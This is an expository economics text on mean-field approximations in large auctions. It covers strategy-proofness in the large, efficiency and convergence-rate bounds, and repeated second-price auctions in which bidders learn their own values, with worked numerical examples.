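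The test covers every such distribution because a bidder may be wrong about what her rivals will do. If truthful reporting were nearly optimal only against the equilibrium distribution, she would need to know that distribution and trust her rivals to follow their equilibrium strategies. In mean-field terms, the stronger requirement makes truthful reporting nearly a best response to every full-support G, so she can report truthfully without estimating G or relying on her rivals to follow those strategies.

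Azevedo and Budish require truthful reporting to be nearly optimal against independently drawn rival reports, not against every list of reports. Suppose there are two units per bidder, and all of one bidder's rivals ask for two units at $100 each. If she also asks for two, demand exactly equals supply and the price is $100. If she asks for only one, the price drops to zero. She could exploit this in a market of any size, but only if she knew the other reports almost exactly. She can't know them that precisely when they are drawn independently, because total demand varies at random.

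Independence alone is not enough. If each rival asks for two units at either $100 or $200 with equal probability, the reports are random, but total demand at $100 is still exactly two units per bidder, so a single bidder can still lower the price by asking for one. Full support prevents this by making every point on the demand curve uncertain, though in some cases it is stronger than necessary. If each rival instead asks for four units at either $25 or $100 with equal probability, the price is about equally likely to be $25 or $100, but a single bidder is very unlikely to determine which.

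Uniform-price auctions pass the test. The proof uses the fact that a bidder who reports truthfully does not envy anyone else's outcome, since all winners pay the same price per unit and she receives the quantity she wants at that price. Pretending to be someone else can help her only by changing the overall distribution of reports, and her influence on that distribution becomes negligible in a large market.

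The Wharton business school adopted a mechanism of this kind to allocate places on courses. In its training manual, the school tells each student that she cannot influence the clearing price because she is "only one of 1600 students". The mechanism is not exactly strategy-proof, but according to Azevedo and Budish, this did not concern administrators, who had been worried about how easily students could manipulate the old mechanism.

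### Pay-your-bid auctions

Pay-your-bid auctions fail the test. In the earlier example with units for 30% of the bidders, a bidder with a value of 0.9 bids only 0.7 in the limit. Under a uniform price, she could bid 0.9 and still pay 0.7. She can't influence the cut-off in either auction, but in the pay-your-bid auction she needs to predict it, which requires knowing something about G. She therefore still has an incentive to shade her bid, however many bidders there are.

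The evidence that Azevedo and Budish review is consistent with this distinction. Studies of government bond auctions find considerable shading under pay-your-bid rules but negligible shading under uniform-price rules, even with as few as 13 bidders. Milton Friedman argued that having to predict the cut-off in pay-your-bid auctions discourages less expert investors and makes it easier for the remaining dealers to collude. Consistent with his argument, participation broadened after the US Treasury adopted uniform-price auctions in the 1990s. Countries that use uniform-price auctions also tend to have less corruption and less concentrated banking, but this is weak evidence because countries with better institutions may choose different auctions.

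Even so, the allocation can be efficient when bidders shade. *Asymptotic Efficiency for Discriminatory Private Value Auctions* (Swinkels, 1999) shows that pay-your-bid auctions become arbitrarily close to efficient as the number of bidders grows, even if bidders have different value distributions and use different strategies. If everyone can predict the cut-off, all bidders with values above it can bid just enough to win.

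Matters are more complicated if bidders have different beliefs about the cut-off. Suppose it will be close to either 2 or 6. A bidder who values a unit at 7 thinks the cut-off has a 90% chance of being 2. Under pay-your-bid rules, she bids just over 2, for an expected payoff of 4.5, because a bid of 6 would win for certain but earn her only 1. A second bidder values a unit at 6.5 and thinks the cut-off has a 90% chance of being 6. She bids just over 6, for a payoff of 0.5, because a bid of 2 would give her only 0.45 on average. If the cut-off turns out to be 6, the second bidder wins a unit and the first does not, even though the first values it more. Under a uniform price, both would bid their values and win.

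Jackson and Kremer, in *The relevance of a choice of auction format in a competitive environment*, find that whether the format matters depends on how supply grows with the number of bidders. If there are few units relative to bidders, both formats are approximately efficient and raise approximately the same revenue. If supply is proportional to the number of bidders, the format matters, and only the uniform-price auction is efficient in all its equilibria.

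### How much value can a large auction lose?

Researchers often measure efficiency by the "price of anarchy", the ratio of the total value bidders receive in the worst equilibrium to the greatest total they could receive. For a first-price auction of one item with independent private values, the worst-case ratio is 1 − 1/e², or about 86%. Value is lost when the item goes to a bidder who doesn't value it most, as can happen in Vickrey's auction with two unequal bidders.

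In *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply*, Hartline, Shah and von Allmen (2026) study this ratio when k units are for sale. Each bidder wants one unit, winners pay their own bids, and values are independent but may have different distributions. In exact Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the ratio tends to 1 as k grows.

Their argument relies on uncertainty about the cut-off being the only source of inefficiency in these auctions. Suppose a bidder values a unit at 1, and the cut-off is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. Her best bid is just above zero, which wins half the time and earns her about 0.5. The average cut-off is 0.4, so her payoff and the average cut-off add up to 0.9, which is 0.1 less than her value. This 0.1 is lost because, half the time, she fails to buy a unit that was available at 0.8. If the cut-off were always 0.4, she would win for certain and earn 0.6, and the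 sum would be 1.

To prove that the cut-off becomes predictable, Hartline and colleagues assume that no value exceeds some maximum H and that values are not too thinly spread. The probability that a bidder's value falls in any given interval of length Δ between 0 and H must be greater than κΔ, where κ is a positive constant. The same H and κ apply to all bidders and all market sizes.

Suppose the cut-off remained uncertain over some interval of bids however large the auction became. A bidder with a value in the upper part of that interval could profit by bidding within it, but would win almost nothing by bidding below it. The density assumption implies that a fixed fraction of bidders have such values, so the number of bids in the interval must grow in proportion to n. But if bids are independent, the number above any given level is predictable to within roughly √k, so the interval can contain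 only slightly more than √k bids. For large k, this contradicts growth in proportion to n.

The density assumption, which Hartline and colleagues describe as mild, excludes some natural cases. It rules out bidders who have only a few possible values and bidders whose values are never low. It also rules out Vickrey's two bidders, because the weaker one has no chance of a value between 1 and 2.

They also consider ε-approximate equilibria, in which no bidder could gain more than ε by changing her bid. This is the relevant case if bidders use mean-field strategies that are only nearly optimal. If nobody bids more than her value, the ratio in the limit is at least

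1 − ζ · ε · (1 + log(H/ε)),

where ζ is a constant that depends on the environment. For small ε, this is 1 − Θ(ε log(1/ε)), meaning that the possible loss in the bound is proportional to ε log(1/ε). With H = 1, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes it about seven times smaller. The loss may persist in the limit because bidders who could gain less than ε have no need to move their bids into the interval where the cut-off is uncertain.

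Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that Swinkels's 1999 method can give a better guarantee of 1 − Θ(ε). Their own approach has the advantage of describing the distribution of the cut-off, and it uses a general technique that may extend to more complicated auctions. By either method, a small error in each bidder's strategy causes only a small loss of total value, even when very many bidders make such errors.

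## How fast the approximation error shrinks

Hartline and colleagues' guarantee for approximate equilibria depends on ε, the most that any bidder could gain by changing her bid. If everyone uses a mean-field rule, ε depends on the number of bidders, n. Many results bound the error by C/√n for some constant C, so quadrupling the number of bidders halves the bound. The size of the error also depends on C and on how error is defined.

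### Three kinds of error

A bidder deciding whether to trust the mean-field rule cares about its exploitability, which is the most that any one bidder could gain by deviating when everyone else uses the rule. A researcher who infers values from bids cares more about the distance between the mean-field rule and the exact equilibrium rule. A seller cares about the error in predicted revenue, and a regulator about the error in predicted total value.

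These errors can shrink at different rates. One example is the earlier pay-your-bid auction, with units for 30% of the bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1. In the continuum limit, everyone with a value above 0.7 bids 0.7 and wins. Everyone else loses with any bid below 0.7, so we assume they bid their values. The table compares this bidding rule with the exact equilibrium of the finite auction.

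| Bidders n | Units k | Exploitability | Largest gap between the rules | Error in predicted revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.056 | 0.121 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |

The bidder with the most to gain has a value of 1. Under the mean-field rule she bids 0.7, like everyone else with a value above 0.7. With a hundred bidders, more than 30 bid 0.7 about half the time, and a lottery then decides who gets the units. Overall, she loses 6% of the time. By bidding slightly more than 0.7 she would win for certain, which would raise her expected payoff from 0.282 to 0.300.

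The gap between the rules is largest for a bidder with a value of exactly 0.7. With a hundred bidders, she bids 0.70 under the mean-field rule and 0.66 in the exact equilibrium. This error is much larger than 0.018, but it reduces her payoff by less than 0.01, because a bidder with that value can't earn much from any bid. Low exploitability therefore doesn't show that a rule is close to an equilibrium rule.

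Both errors fall by a factor of about three when n increases tenfold, which is the 1/√n rate. The revenue error falls by a factor of about ten, because the mean-field prediction is 0.7 per unit and the exact equilibrium yields 0.7n/(n + 1).

The prediction's error also depends on how bidders are assumed to play. If ten bidders used the mean-field rule, the seller would receive 0.682 per unit and the prediction would be off by 0.018, compared with 0.064 if they played the exact equilibrium. A test in which simulated bidders follow the mean-field rule measures the smaller error.

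### The standard argument

The usual proof of a 1/√n bound begins with sampling error. If each of n bidders independently draws one of c possible bids from G, the share who make a bid with probability p has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). The distance between the actual bids and G is the sum, over all possible bids, of the absolute difference between each bid's share and its probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average distance is at most √(c/n). With ten equally likely bids and a hundred bidders, each share is typically within 3 percentage points of 10%. The average distance is about 0.24, and the bound is 0.32.

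The next step requires payoffs to be Lipschitz in the bid distribution. This means that there is a constant K such that moving the distribution by a distance d never changes a bidder's payoff by more than Kd. A bidder's expected payoff in the finite game is then close to her mean-field payoff for every bid she might make. The difference is at most

e = K · (√(c/n) + 2/n).

The 2/n is there because her own bid is one of the n and doesn't come from G.

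Any deviation from the mean-field bid earns a bidder at most e more in the finite game than in the mean-field model. In the model, the deviation does no better than the mean-field bid, and the mean-field bid earns at most e less in the finite game than in the model. The bidder can therefore gain at most 2e by deviating, and this bound is proportional to 1/√n for large n.

Corecco and colleagues prove a version of this for games with several rounds, in which each player's situation can change between rounds. If payoffs and the probabilities of these changes are Lipschitz, and players' situations change independently given the current distribution, then exploitability is again O(1/√n), and so is the error in any Lipschitz measure of overall performance when the players use the mean-field rule.

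### When fluctuations cancel

For smooth payoffs, the argument is too pessimistic because it treats every fluctuation as harmful. Suppose a player's payoff is u(x), where x is the share of others who take some action, and each takes it with probability p. Expanding u around p gives

E[u(x)] ≈ u(p) + u′(p) · E[x − p] + ½u″(p) · p(1 − p)/n.

The middle term is zero because the mean of x is p, which leaves an error of order 1/n. For example, if u(x) = x², p = 0.3 and n = 100, a typical fluctuation in x changes the payoff by 0.027, but the average payoff differs from the mean-field payoff by 0.0021.

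A player's own influence on the distribution is usually of order 1/n too, so smooth payoffs often give exploitability of order 1/n. *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2025) gives an example in which exploitability can be calculated exactly. Drivers choose between a narrow road, where the travel time is twice the share of drivers using it, and a wide road, where the travel time equals the share. With a continuum of drivers, a third take the narrow road and every trip takes 2/3. If each of n drivers instead independently takes the narrow road with probability 1/3, the expected travel time is (2n + 4)/(3n) on the narrow road and (2n + 1)/(3n) on the wide one, because each driver adds to the congestion on the road she picks. A driver who always took the wide road instead of randomizing would save 1/(3n) on average. With twenty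 drivers, that is 0.017 on an average trip of 0.70.

The cancellation fails if the payoff has a kink at p. For example, the average of |x − p| is about 0.8 standard deviations, so it shrinks only as 1/√n. The bidders who all bid 0.7 in the pay-your-bid auction face such a kink. In the limit there are exactly enough units for them. If more of them turn up, each is less likely to win, but if fewer turn up, their win probability stays at 1. Revenue has no such kink in this example. Average revenue per unit equals the average value of the highest-value loser. With a hundred bidders, that value has a standard deviation of 0.046, but deviations above and below the prediction nearly cancel, leaving the average only 0.007 below it.

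Tembine's "non-asymptotic" ε² bound on the effect of replacing unequal bidders with average ones also relies on first-order terms cancelling. But those terms come from differences of size ε between bidders, not from random draws. A finite auction with n identical bidders must still be solved, and the bound does not show how well a continuum would approximate that auction. Tembine acknowledges that the approach is unrelated to convergence from the law of large numbers.

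Tembine also states a stronger bound, in which the error is proportional to ε²/(n − 1). Its derivation omits a second-derivative term, and the bound is false in general. One counterexample is a payoff equal to the average of the squares of the players' actions, which satisfies Tembine's assumptions. If half the players choose m + ε and half choose m − ε, the payoff is m² + ε². Replacing everyone with the average player therefore causes an error of ε² however many players there are, whereas the stated bound for 102 players would be ε²/101. In Tembine's two-player example, the error is about 1 in 4 million because the players are assumed to differ by only about a thousandth.

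### Why auctions break the Lipschitz step

In the continuum limit of the pay-your-bid auction, every winner bids the clearing price of 0.7, and these bids exactly use up the supply, so a bid of 0.699 loses. If slightly fewer people bid 0.7, some units are left over, and 0.699 may win. An arbitrarily small change in the bid distribution can therefore change a win probability from 0 to 1, so no constant K works.

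The mean-field rule can stay highly exploitable in a market of any size. This happens if everyone in the example with a value below 0.7 bids zero instead of her value. In the continuum this is still an equilibrium, because the bids of 0.7 take all the units and a bid between 0 and 0.7 wins nothing. But with a hundred bidders and thirty units, almost half the time fewer than thirty rivals bid 0.7, and a bidder with a value just below 0.7 can then get a unit for a penny. Bidding a penny instead of zero raises her chance of winning from about 3%, in the lottery among those who bid zero, to 49%. Her expected gain is about 0.32, and it approaches 0.35 as the market grows.

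This cannot happen when the losers bid their values. A bidder who goes much below 0.7 is then outbid by many rivals, so she can profit only from bids in the narrow range where winning is uncertain.

### A bound for sequential auctions

Corecco and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They study auctions with a fixed number of rounds and finitely many possible values and bids. In each round, the active bidders submit bids, and the seller decides what share of the population can win, possibly after looking at the bid distribution. The highest bids win, with a lottery for ties, and a winner's payment can depend on her own bid and on the bid distribution. Winners drop out but may re-enter later, and bidders' values may change after each round. The probabilities of these changes can depend on the state of the whole population. The model covers goods that sellers auction in batches,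 such as government debt, broadcast licences and fish.

In the mean-field version, if there are units for a share α of the population, a bid of b wins with probability

(α − share bidding more than b) / (share bidding exactly b),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. For example, suppose there are units for 30% of the bidders, 20% bid more than 0.70 and 25% bid exactly 0.70. The higher bidders leave units for 10%, so a bid of 0.70 wins with probability 0.10/0.25, or 40%.

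This function jumps only if nobody bids b and the bids above b exactly use up the supply. Corecco and colleagues call the condition that no such b exists "no zero-dominance". When losers bid zero, the condition fails at every bid between 0 and 0.7. It holds when losers bid their values, provided that there are possible values at each bid level just below the cut-off.

Their theorem is that if a rule satisfies this condition in every round, and the seller's rules, the bidders' utilities and the changes in values are all Lipschitz, then

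exploitability with n bidders ≤ exploitability in the mean-field model + O(1/√n).

The first term on the right is zero for an exact mean-field equilibrium. Including it lets the theorem also cover approximate solutions, the kind computers usually find.

The proof must also account for dependence between bidders' outcomes, since when one bidder wins a unit, another doesn't. This negative correlation helps because it makes the number of winners with any given value more predictable. The jumps also affect the population less than they affect an individual. A small shift in bids may turn one person's certain win into a certain loss, but it hardly changes the number of winners. Corecco and colleagues show that if supply is fixed and two bid distributions are close, the populations of losers they leave are always at least as close. Their 1/√n bound on the error in predicted revenue therefore doesn't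 need the no-zero-dominance condition.

An exact mean-field equilibrium may violate the condition. Corecco and colleagues therefore give bidders a small artificial bonus for randomising, so that every possible bid has positive probability and the condition always holds. The resulting rule is an approximate equilibrium of the original model, and a smaller bonus makes the approximation better.

With this remedy, however, the constant in the bound can be large, because it contains one divided by the smallest of a few shares, including the share of bidders at the cut-off and the share at the next bid down. That factor is 100 if bidders spread evenly over a hundred bid levels, and far larger if hardly anyone makes the next bid down. With the bonus that Corecco and colleagues use in their experiments, a bid that earns 0.01 less than the best one is only about 1/22,000 as likely. Shrinking the bonus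 brings the rule closer to a mean-field equilibrium but can make the bound for a finite market much weaker.

The constant can also grow exponentially with the number of rounds. An unexpected distribution of winners in one round changes who bids in the next, and may change how much the seller offers and how values develop. If each round can double the distance between the actual and predicted populations, the errors from ten rounds can add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, or 1,023 times the error from one. Corecco and colleagues show that the growth is only polynomial in some cases, such as when every bid has positive probability and bidders' values change independently of the rest of the population.

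In experiments by Corecco and colleagues, the error was much smaller than these constants would suggest. In the main experiments, bidders have about a hundred possible values and take part in four or five rounds. In one setting, values start out uniform, there are enough units for 80% of the bidders, and winners leave for good. In another, values change between rounds, and in a third, bidders can re-enter with probability 0.3. The researchers trained neural networks to maximise predicted revenue by choosing the supply and the payments. They then simulated the resulting auctions and found that revenue was very close to the prediction with only about a hundred bidders.

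Those simulated bidders used the mean-field rule, so the test shows that the model predicts the rule's consequences, but not that real bidders would follow it. A separate experiment tested whether a bidder could gain by deviating from the rule. In a first-price version of the four-round auction with 1,000 bidders, 999 used the mean-field rule, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm searched for a better strategy for the last one but failed to beat the mean-field payoff. This is encouraging, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no profitable deviation exists, and we would expect the gain to be small with 1,000 bidders. In the one-shot example above, the gain was 0.006.

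### What happens when bidders see the other bids

Exploitability is an average over what rivals might do, so a bidder may still regret her bid once she sees theirs. In many large games such regret becomes unimportant, which is why equilibria still hold when Kalai changes the timing or information, adds announcements, or lets players revise their choices repeatedly.

In a game with a thousand men and a thousand women, each player chooses heads or tails. A man's payoff is the share of women whose choice he matches, and a woman's is the share of men whose choice she doesn't match. In equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. If 45% of the women happen to choose heads, a man who chose heads would gain 0.1 by switching. The chance that some men could gain more than 0.1 by switching would be 27% if there were only a hundred women, but is 0.14% with a thousand.

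Kalai notes in *Structural Robustness of Large Games* that the typical gain from switching shrinks only as 1/√n, but the probability that it exceeds a fixed amount shrinks exponentially. The exponential rate matters because a game with many players and many chances to revise has many occasions for regret. *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* concludes from this rate that equilibria survive major changes to the order of moves. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) review this work in *Large Games* and find it somewhat surprising that adding players increases stability.

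Kalai's theorem requires payoffs to respond continuously to the distribution of others' types and actions, and to the same degree however many players there are. Many auctions don't meet this requirement. Among the million bidders randomly paired in first-price auctions, for example, one with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4. When she wins, her rival's bid is 0.2 on average, so had she known that bid, she could have won for half as much on average. Even in a market this large, her payoff depends on one rival's bid rather than the overall distribution.

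Kalai also starts from an exact equilibrium of the finite game. Chen and colleagues start from an equilibrium of the continuum game and prove that players in a finite game who adopt its strategies are in an approximate equilibrium, with an error that disappears as the number of players grows. After players randomise, their actual choices also form an approximate equilibrium with probability approaching 1. "Approximate" here allows a small share of players to have larger gains from deviating.

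Their main condition is that players with similar payoff functions use similar strategies, with exceptions that have probability zero in the continuum. To show why this matters, they construct a game with a player for every number between 0 and 1. Each player chooses 0 or 1 and wants to be far from the average choice. Players at irrational numbers randomise so that the average is one half, while those at rational numbers always choose 1. This is an equilibrium because the rational numbers make up a negligible part of the continuum. But in a finite version with players at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, every player is at a rational number and so chooses 1. Each player could then gain almost 1 by switching to 0.

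The condition holds if there are finitely many kinds of player, and an increasing bidding rule is unlikely to violate it. But Chen and colleagues also assume that payoffs are continuous in the distribution of actions, which again excludes auctions where the win probability jumps. They don't give a rate of convergence, so bidders can't use their theorem to work out how many rivals are enough for the approximation to be accurate.

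### A market of twenty bidders

A convergence rate without a constant doesn't tell the reader how large the error can be for a given number of bidders, n. For n = 20, 1/√n is about 0.22, but an O(1/√n) bound doesn't mean that the error is about 0.22. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the constant is 10, the bound is about 2.2, which is uninformative because no bidder can gain more than 1.

The explicit constants in Corecco and colleagues' proof are too large to give a useful bound for auctions of this size. With a hundred possible values and a hundred possible bids, one term in their bound on the distance between the actual and predicted distributions is √(10,000/n), where n is the number of bidders. This term is about 22 for twenty bidders. Since the distance can never exceed 2, the term is uninformative until there are more than 2,500 bidders. Predicted revenue was accurate with about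 a hundred bidders, so the bound must be very loose in these auctions.

Estimating the error in a small market by scaling from a large one is also unreliable. In the pay-your-bid example, exploitability with 1,000 bidders is 0.0058. Multiplying by √(1,000/20) gives 0.041 for twenty bidders, close to the true figure of 0.040. But the same calculation for the revenue error gives 0.005, when the true error is 0.033. The estimate is too low because the revenue error shrinks faster than 1/√n as the market grows, which an upper bound on the rate can't show.

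With only twenty bidders, it is better to calculate exploitability directly, by assuming that nineteen bidders follow the mean-field rule and finding the twentieth's best reply. In the example, with six units for sale, this requires only a sum over a binomial distribution. A bidder with a value of 1 earns 0.260 from the mean-field bid and could earn 0.300, or 15% more, by bidding slightly higher, which may be enough to make her deviate. The calculation assumes that the rivals' values are independent. Errors from a common shock would not shrink in a larger market. In a sequential auction, the best reply is harder to find because a deviation must specify a bid for every round and every value she might have in that round.

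## Repeated auctions where bidders learn their own values

Iyer and colleagues study advertisers who learn what a click is worth by winning auctions, so a higher bid today can help them bid better later. In the model, a seller offers identical items to n bidders in a sequence of second-price auctions. In each auction, m randomly chosen bidders compete.

Each bidder has a value v between 0 and 1, which she does not know. An item she wins pays her 1 with probability v and nothing otherwise. In sponsored search, v might be the chance that a click leads to a sale. After each auction she stays in the market with probability δ, and if she leaves, a newcomer takes her place. On average she takes part in 1/(1 − δ) auctions.

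Her belief about v is a beta distribution, which two numbers, s₁ and s₂, describe completely. Her expected value is s₁/(s₁ + s₂). An item that pays adds one to s₁, an item that does not pay adds one to s₂, and losing an auction changes neither number. If she starts at (1, 1), she considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely and expects 1/2. Her first item moves this to 2/3 or 1/3. At (10, 10) she also expects 1/2, but another item moves her only to about 0.52 or 0.48.

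### The conjoint valuation

Suppose the bidder treats G as fixed and believes that her m − 1 rivals in each auction draw their bids independently from it. A bid of b then wins with probability q(b) = G(b)^(m−1). Let p(b) be her expected payment, counting zero when she loses. Write s for her current belief, μ(s) for the value she expects, and s⁺ and s⁻ for her beliefs after an item that pays and one that doesn't. If V(s) is the most she can expect to earn during the rest of her time in the market, it satisfies the Bellman equation

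V(s) = max over b of { q(b)μ(s) − p(b) + δq(b)[μ(s)V(s⁺) + (1 − μ(s))V(s⁻)] + δ(1 − q(b))V(s) }.

The first two terms are her payoff in the current auction. The next is her future payoff if she wins and updates her belief, and the last is her future payoff if she loses and learns nothing. Collecting everything that multiplies q(b) gives

V(s) = max over b of { q(b)C(s) − p(b) } + δV(s), where

C(s) = μ(s) + δ[μ(s)V(s⁺) + (1 − μ(s))V(s⁻) − V(s)].

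The expression in braces is a bidder's payoff in a one-shot second-price auction when she knows the item is worth C(s) to her. Her best bid is therefore C(s), which Iyer and colleagues call the conjoint valuation. It equals her current expected value for the item plus the discounted gain from one more observation.

The second part, the overbid, is never negative. A bidder could always ignore what she learns and keep bidding μ(s), so an observation cannot make her worse off on average. Unlike in a one-shot second-price auction, she needs to know G to choose her bid, because the gain from learning depends on the prices she expects to pay later. But she does not need to track any rival's beliefs.

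The same rearrangement works for other links between auctions. *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions* (Johari, 2012) applies it to a bidder who knows her value but wants only one item. If she wins, she gives up the chance of buying later, so she bids v − δV, where V is now her expected payoff from staying in the market. With v = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and a single rival whose bids are uniform between 0 and 1, she bids 0.32. Budgets also make bidders bid below their values, because money spent in one auction is not available in later ones.

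### A case where one win is enough

Suppose a bidder's value v is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so her first win reveals it. She stays with probability 0.9, and in each auction she faces one rival, whose bid is uniform between 0 and 1.

If she learns that v = 1, she bids 1, always wins and pays 0.5 on average. She then expects to earn 0.5 in each of ten auctions, or 5 in total. If she learns that v = 0, she earns nothing more. Before her first win, a bid of C gives her C²/2 per auction in the one-shot problem, so V = (C²/2)/(1 − 0.9) = 5C². Substituting these payoffs into the formula gives

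C = 0.5 + 0.9 · (0.5 × 5 − 5C²), so C ≈ 0.68.

She bids 0.68 for an item that is worth 0.5 to her on average. Her expected total payoff is 2.30, compared with 2.27 if she bid 0.5 until her first win. The overbid adds little because a bid of 0.5 wins half of the auctions, so she would soon learn her value anyway.

With nine rivals of the same kind, a bid of 0.5 wins only once in 512 auctions. She now bids 0.82 until her first win, which gives her about fifteen times the payoff of bidding 0.5 until then. The table shows how this bid depends on the competition and on how long she expects to stay.

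| Expected number of auctions | One rival | Nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A longer stay always raises her bid because she has more time to use what she learns. More rivals can raise or lower her bid, because they make it harder to learn cheaply but also reduce the profit from knowing that v = 1, from 0.5 to 0.1 per auction. The second effect is stronger if she expects to stay for only two auctions.

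### A distribution that reproduces itself

In this example, uniform bids cannot be an equilibrium. If everyone used the rule, the only bids would be 0, 0.68 and 1.

In the equilibrium with one rival per auction, an uninformed bidder wins half the time, because she beats bidders who know that v = 0, loses to the equal number who know that v = 1, and has an even chance against another uninformed bidder. She stays uninformed only if she loses, and 10% of bidders are replaced after each auction, so she is still present and uninformed after the next one with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Since newcomers start uninformed, the uninformed share settles at 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. Bidders who know that v = 0 and those who know that v = 1 each make up about 41%.

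The conjoint valuation against these rivals is 0.57. In equilibrium, 41% of bids are 0, 18% are 0.57 and 41% are 1. Uninformed bidders pay less to learn their values than they would against uniform bids, because with many rivals bidding zero, they can expect to learn for free soon.

With beta beliefs, there are infinitely many possible beliefs and no such shortcut. Iyer and colleagues instead prove that the map from an assumed G to the resulting bid distribution has a fixed point, which is a G that the map leaves unchanged. To apply the map, they find the conjoint valuation for every belief, then follow a large population of bidders who bid their conjoint valuations until the mix of beliefs stops changing. Because bidders depart, there is exactly one such mix.

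The proof needs the map to be continuous, so that a small change in the assumed G cannot cause a jump in the resulting bids. A discontinuous map might have no fixed point. For example, the function on [0, 1] that sends every number below 1/2 to 1 and every other number to 0 leaves no number unchanged. Continuity alone is not enough, because x + 1 is continuous on the number line but moves every number. The proof therefore also needs compactness, which here means that any sequence of bid distributions produced by the map has a subsequence that converges to an allowed distribution.

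To prove continuity, Iyer and colleagues first show that bids change by at most a constant times the change in G. They also show that a bidder with better news about her value always bids more. So if newcomers' values and initial beliefs have a smooth joint distribution, no single bid is common enough to make G jump. To prove compactness, they assume that newcomers' initial beliefs lie in a bounded range, which lets them limit how steeply G can rise. A sequence of these distributions therefore cannot approach one with a jump.

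The two-value example violates the smoothness assumption because all newcomers share one belief and make the same bid. The violation doesn't matter in that example, because when two newcomers tie, the winner pays exactly what winning is worth to her. In general, though, a jump in G can abruptly change a bidder's chance of winning, and hence of learning. The existence proof also does not show that the equilibrium is unique or that a market would reach it.

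### Tracing who has met whom

In a finite market, the bidders' histories are linked. If Ann outbids Beth today, Beth learns nothing about her own value and may bid differently tomorrow than she would have after a win. If Beth then meets Carol, Ann has indirectly affected Carol. A bidder who remembered all her past auctions might be able to exploit these links.

Suppose every bidder except one follows the mean-field strategy. Iyer and colleagues prove in their approximation theorem that the most the remaining bidder could gain from any other strategy, including one that uses her whole history, tends to zero as n grows and m stays fixed.

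The proof traces who has met whom. A bidder's interaction set contains everyone who could have influenced her or whom she could have influenced, directly or through others. Suppose the market pairs all n bidders at random in each round and nobody leaves. After t rounds, the histories that could have influenced two given bidders overlap with probability about 4^t/(3n), when this number is small. With a million bidders, the probability is about 0.03% after five rounds and 2% after eight. For any fixed number of rounds, it tends to zero as n grows.

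In a large enough market, the rivals a bidder meets over a fixed period have almost certainly had no contact with her or with each other, even indirectly. Their beliefs are then nearly independent, and she faces almost the same decision as in the mean-field model. Later auctions matter little because she will probably have left by then.

This is an instance of propagation of chaos, an idea from the physics of gases. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann assumed that two randomly chosen particles of a gas are statistically independent, despite their collisions. Mark Kac later gave this "molecular chaos" a rigorous definition (Chaintron and Diez, 2022, *Propagation of chaos*). A sequence of increasingly large exchangeable systems is chaotic if the joint distribution of any fixed number of particles approaches that of independent draws from a single distribution f. Chaos propagates if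 a sequence that starts out chaotic remains chaotic at later times.

Chaintron and Diez also give two equivalent conditions. It is enough to check pairs of particles, or to show that the actual distribution of all the particles approaches f, with no randomness left. In an auction market, near-independence between two bidders therefore goes together with a predictable bid distribution. A common shock would prevent both. Iyer and colleagues exclude such shocks by assuming that newcomers' values and beliefs are independent of the rest of the market.

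They also prove a version of the theorem for a bidder who reconsiders partway through. If everyone has followed the mean-field strategy so far, then with probability approaching 1 she has seen a history after which she could gain almost nothing by abandoning it. This is weaker than perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires her strategy to be optimal after every history, including unlikely ones.

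Both theorems give a limit but no rate, so they do not show whether a market of a thousand bidders is large enough. Extracting a number from the proof would not help either. With δ = 0.9, it takes 44 auctions before fewer than 1% of bidders remain. If each auction has two bidders, there could by then be more than 100 billion contacts behind a single bid on average, even allowing for departures. Their histories could not stay separate in any real market. But overlapping histories need not matter much, because a chance meeting thirty auctions ago, several contacts removed, hardly affects today's bid. The error in a real market is probably far smaller than this count suggests, although neither theorem establishes this.

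The tracing technique comes from *Chaos hypothesis for a system interacting through shared resources* (1994), by Graham and Méléard, who do obtain a speed of convergence for the systems they study. The auction theorem also covers only finite periods, as Johari points out, and a longer period may require a larger market. Mathematicians have proved bounds that hold equally well at all times for some systems of particles. *A note on uniform in time mean-field limit in graphs* (2022) proves such bounds for particles on a random network, under conditions that include a force pulling the particles back when they stray too far and a network with enough connections.

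### When the same bidders keep meeting

The model's weakest assumption is that bidders are matched at random from a large pool. Suppose instead that a million bidders form permanent pairs, and the two bidders in each pair face only each other in every auction. The market is then half a million separate two-player games, so adding more pairs would not make the mean-field strategy more reliable.

The key factor is how often bidders can expect to meet again. Repeat meetings are rare when 10,000 bidders are randomly assigned to auctions of ten bidders each. With only twenty bidders, however, a bidder meets each rival about 47 times in a hundred auctions, which is plenty of opportunity to study them.

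Repeated meetings also give a bidder a reason to influence what a rival learns. In the equilibrium of the two-value example, a bidder who knows that v = 1 pays 0.57 when she beats an uninformed rival, for a profit of 0.43. If the rival has also learned that v = 1, both bid 1 and neither makes a profit. The informed bidder therefore benefits from outbidding a regular rival to keep that rival uninformed. In a large, well-mixed market this motive disappears, because her next rival will be someone else.

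Bidders who meet repeatedly can also collude. Two informed bidders with v = 1 could take turns bidding zero, so that each gets half the items free. If one deviated, the other could punish her by bidding 1 in every future auction. Such favours and threats don't work between bidders who will probably never meet again.

Even without an agreement, a bidder can exploit a rival whose bids respond to recent results. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) studies a bidding algorithm for repeated first-price auctions in which a run of wins by one bidder affects later bids. In one example, one bidder values each item at 7, the other values it at 5, and a single win counts as a run. The bidder with the lower value can then profit by departing from the algorithm, winning every third auction for an overall payoff of 2/3. This opportunity depends on how her rival reacts, so no fixed G could reveal it.

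Johari notes that the mean-field approach works at two extremes, when bidders meet a few new rivals each time and when everyone meets everyone each time. He lists more complicated patterns, such as networks that change over time, as an open problem. The result for particles on a random network requires the network to be dense, whereas permanent pairs form about the sparsest network possible.

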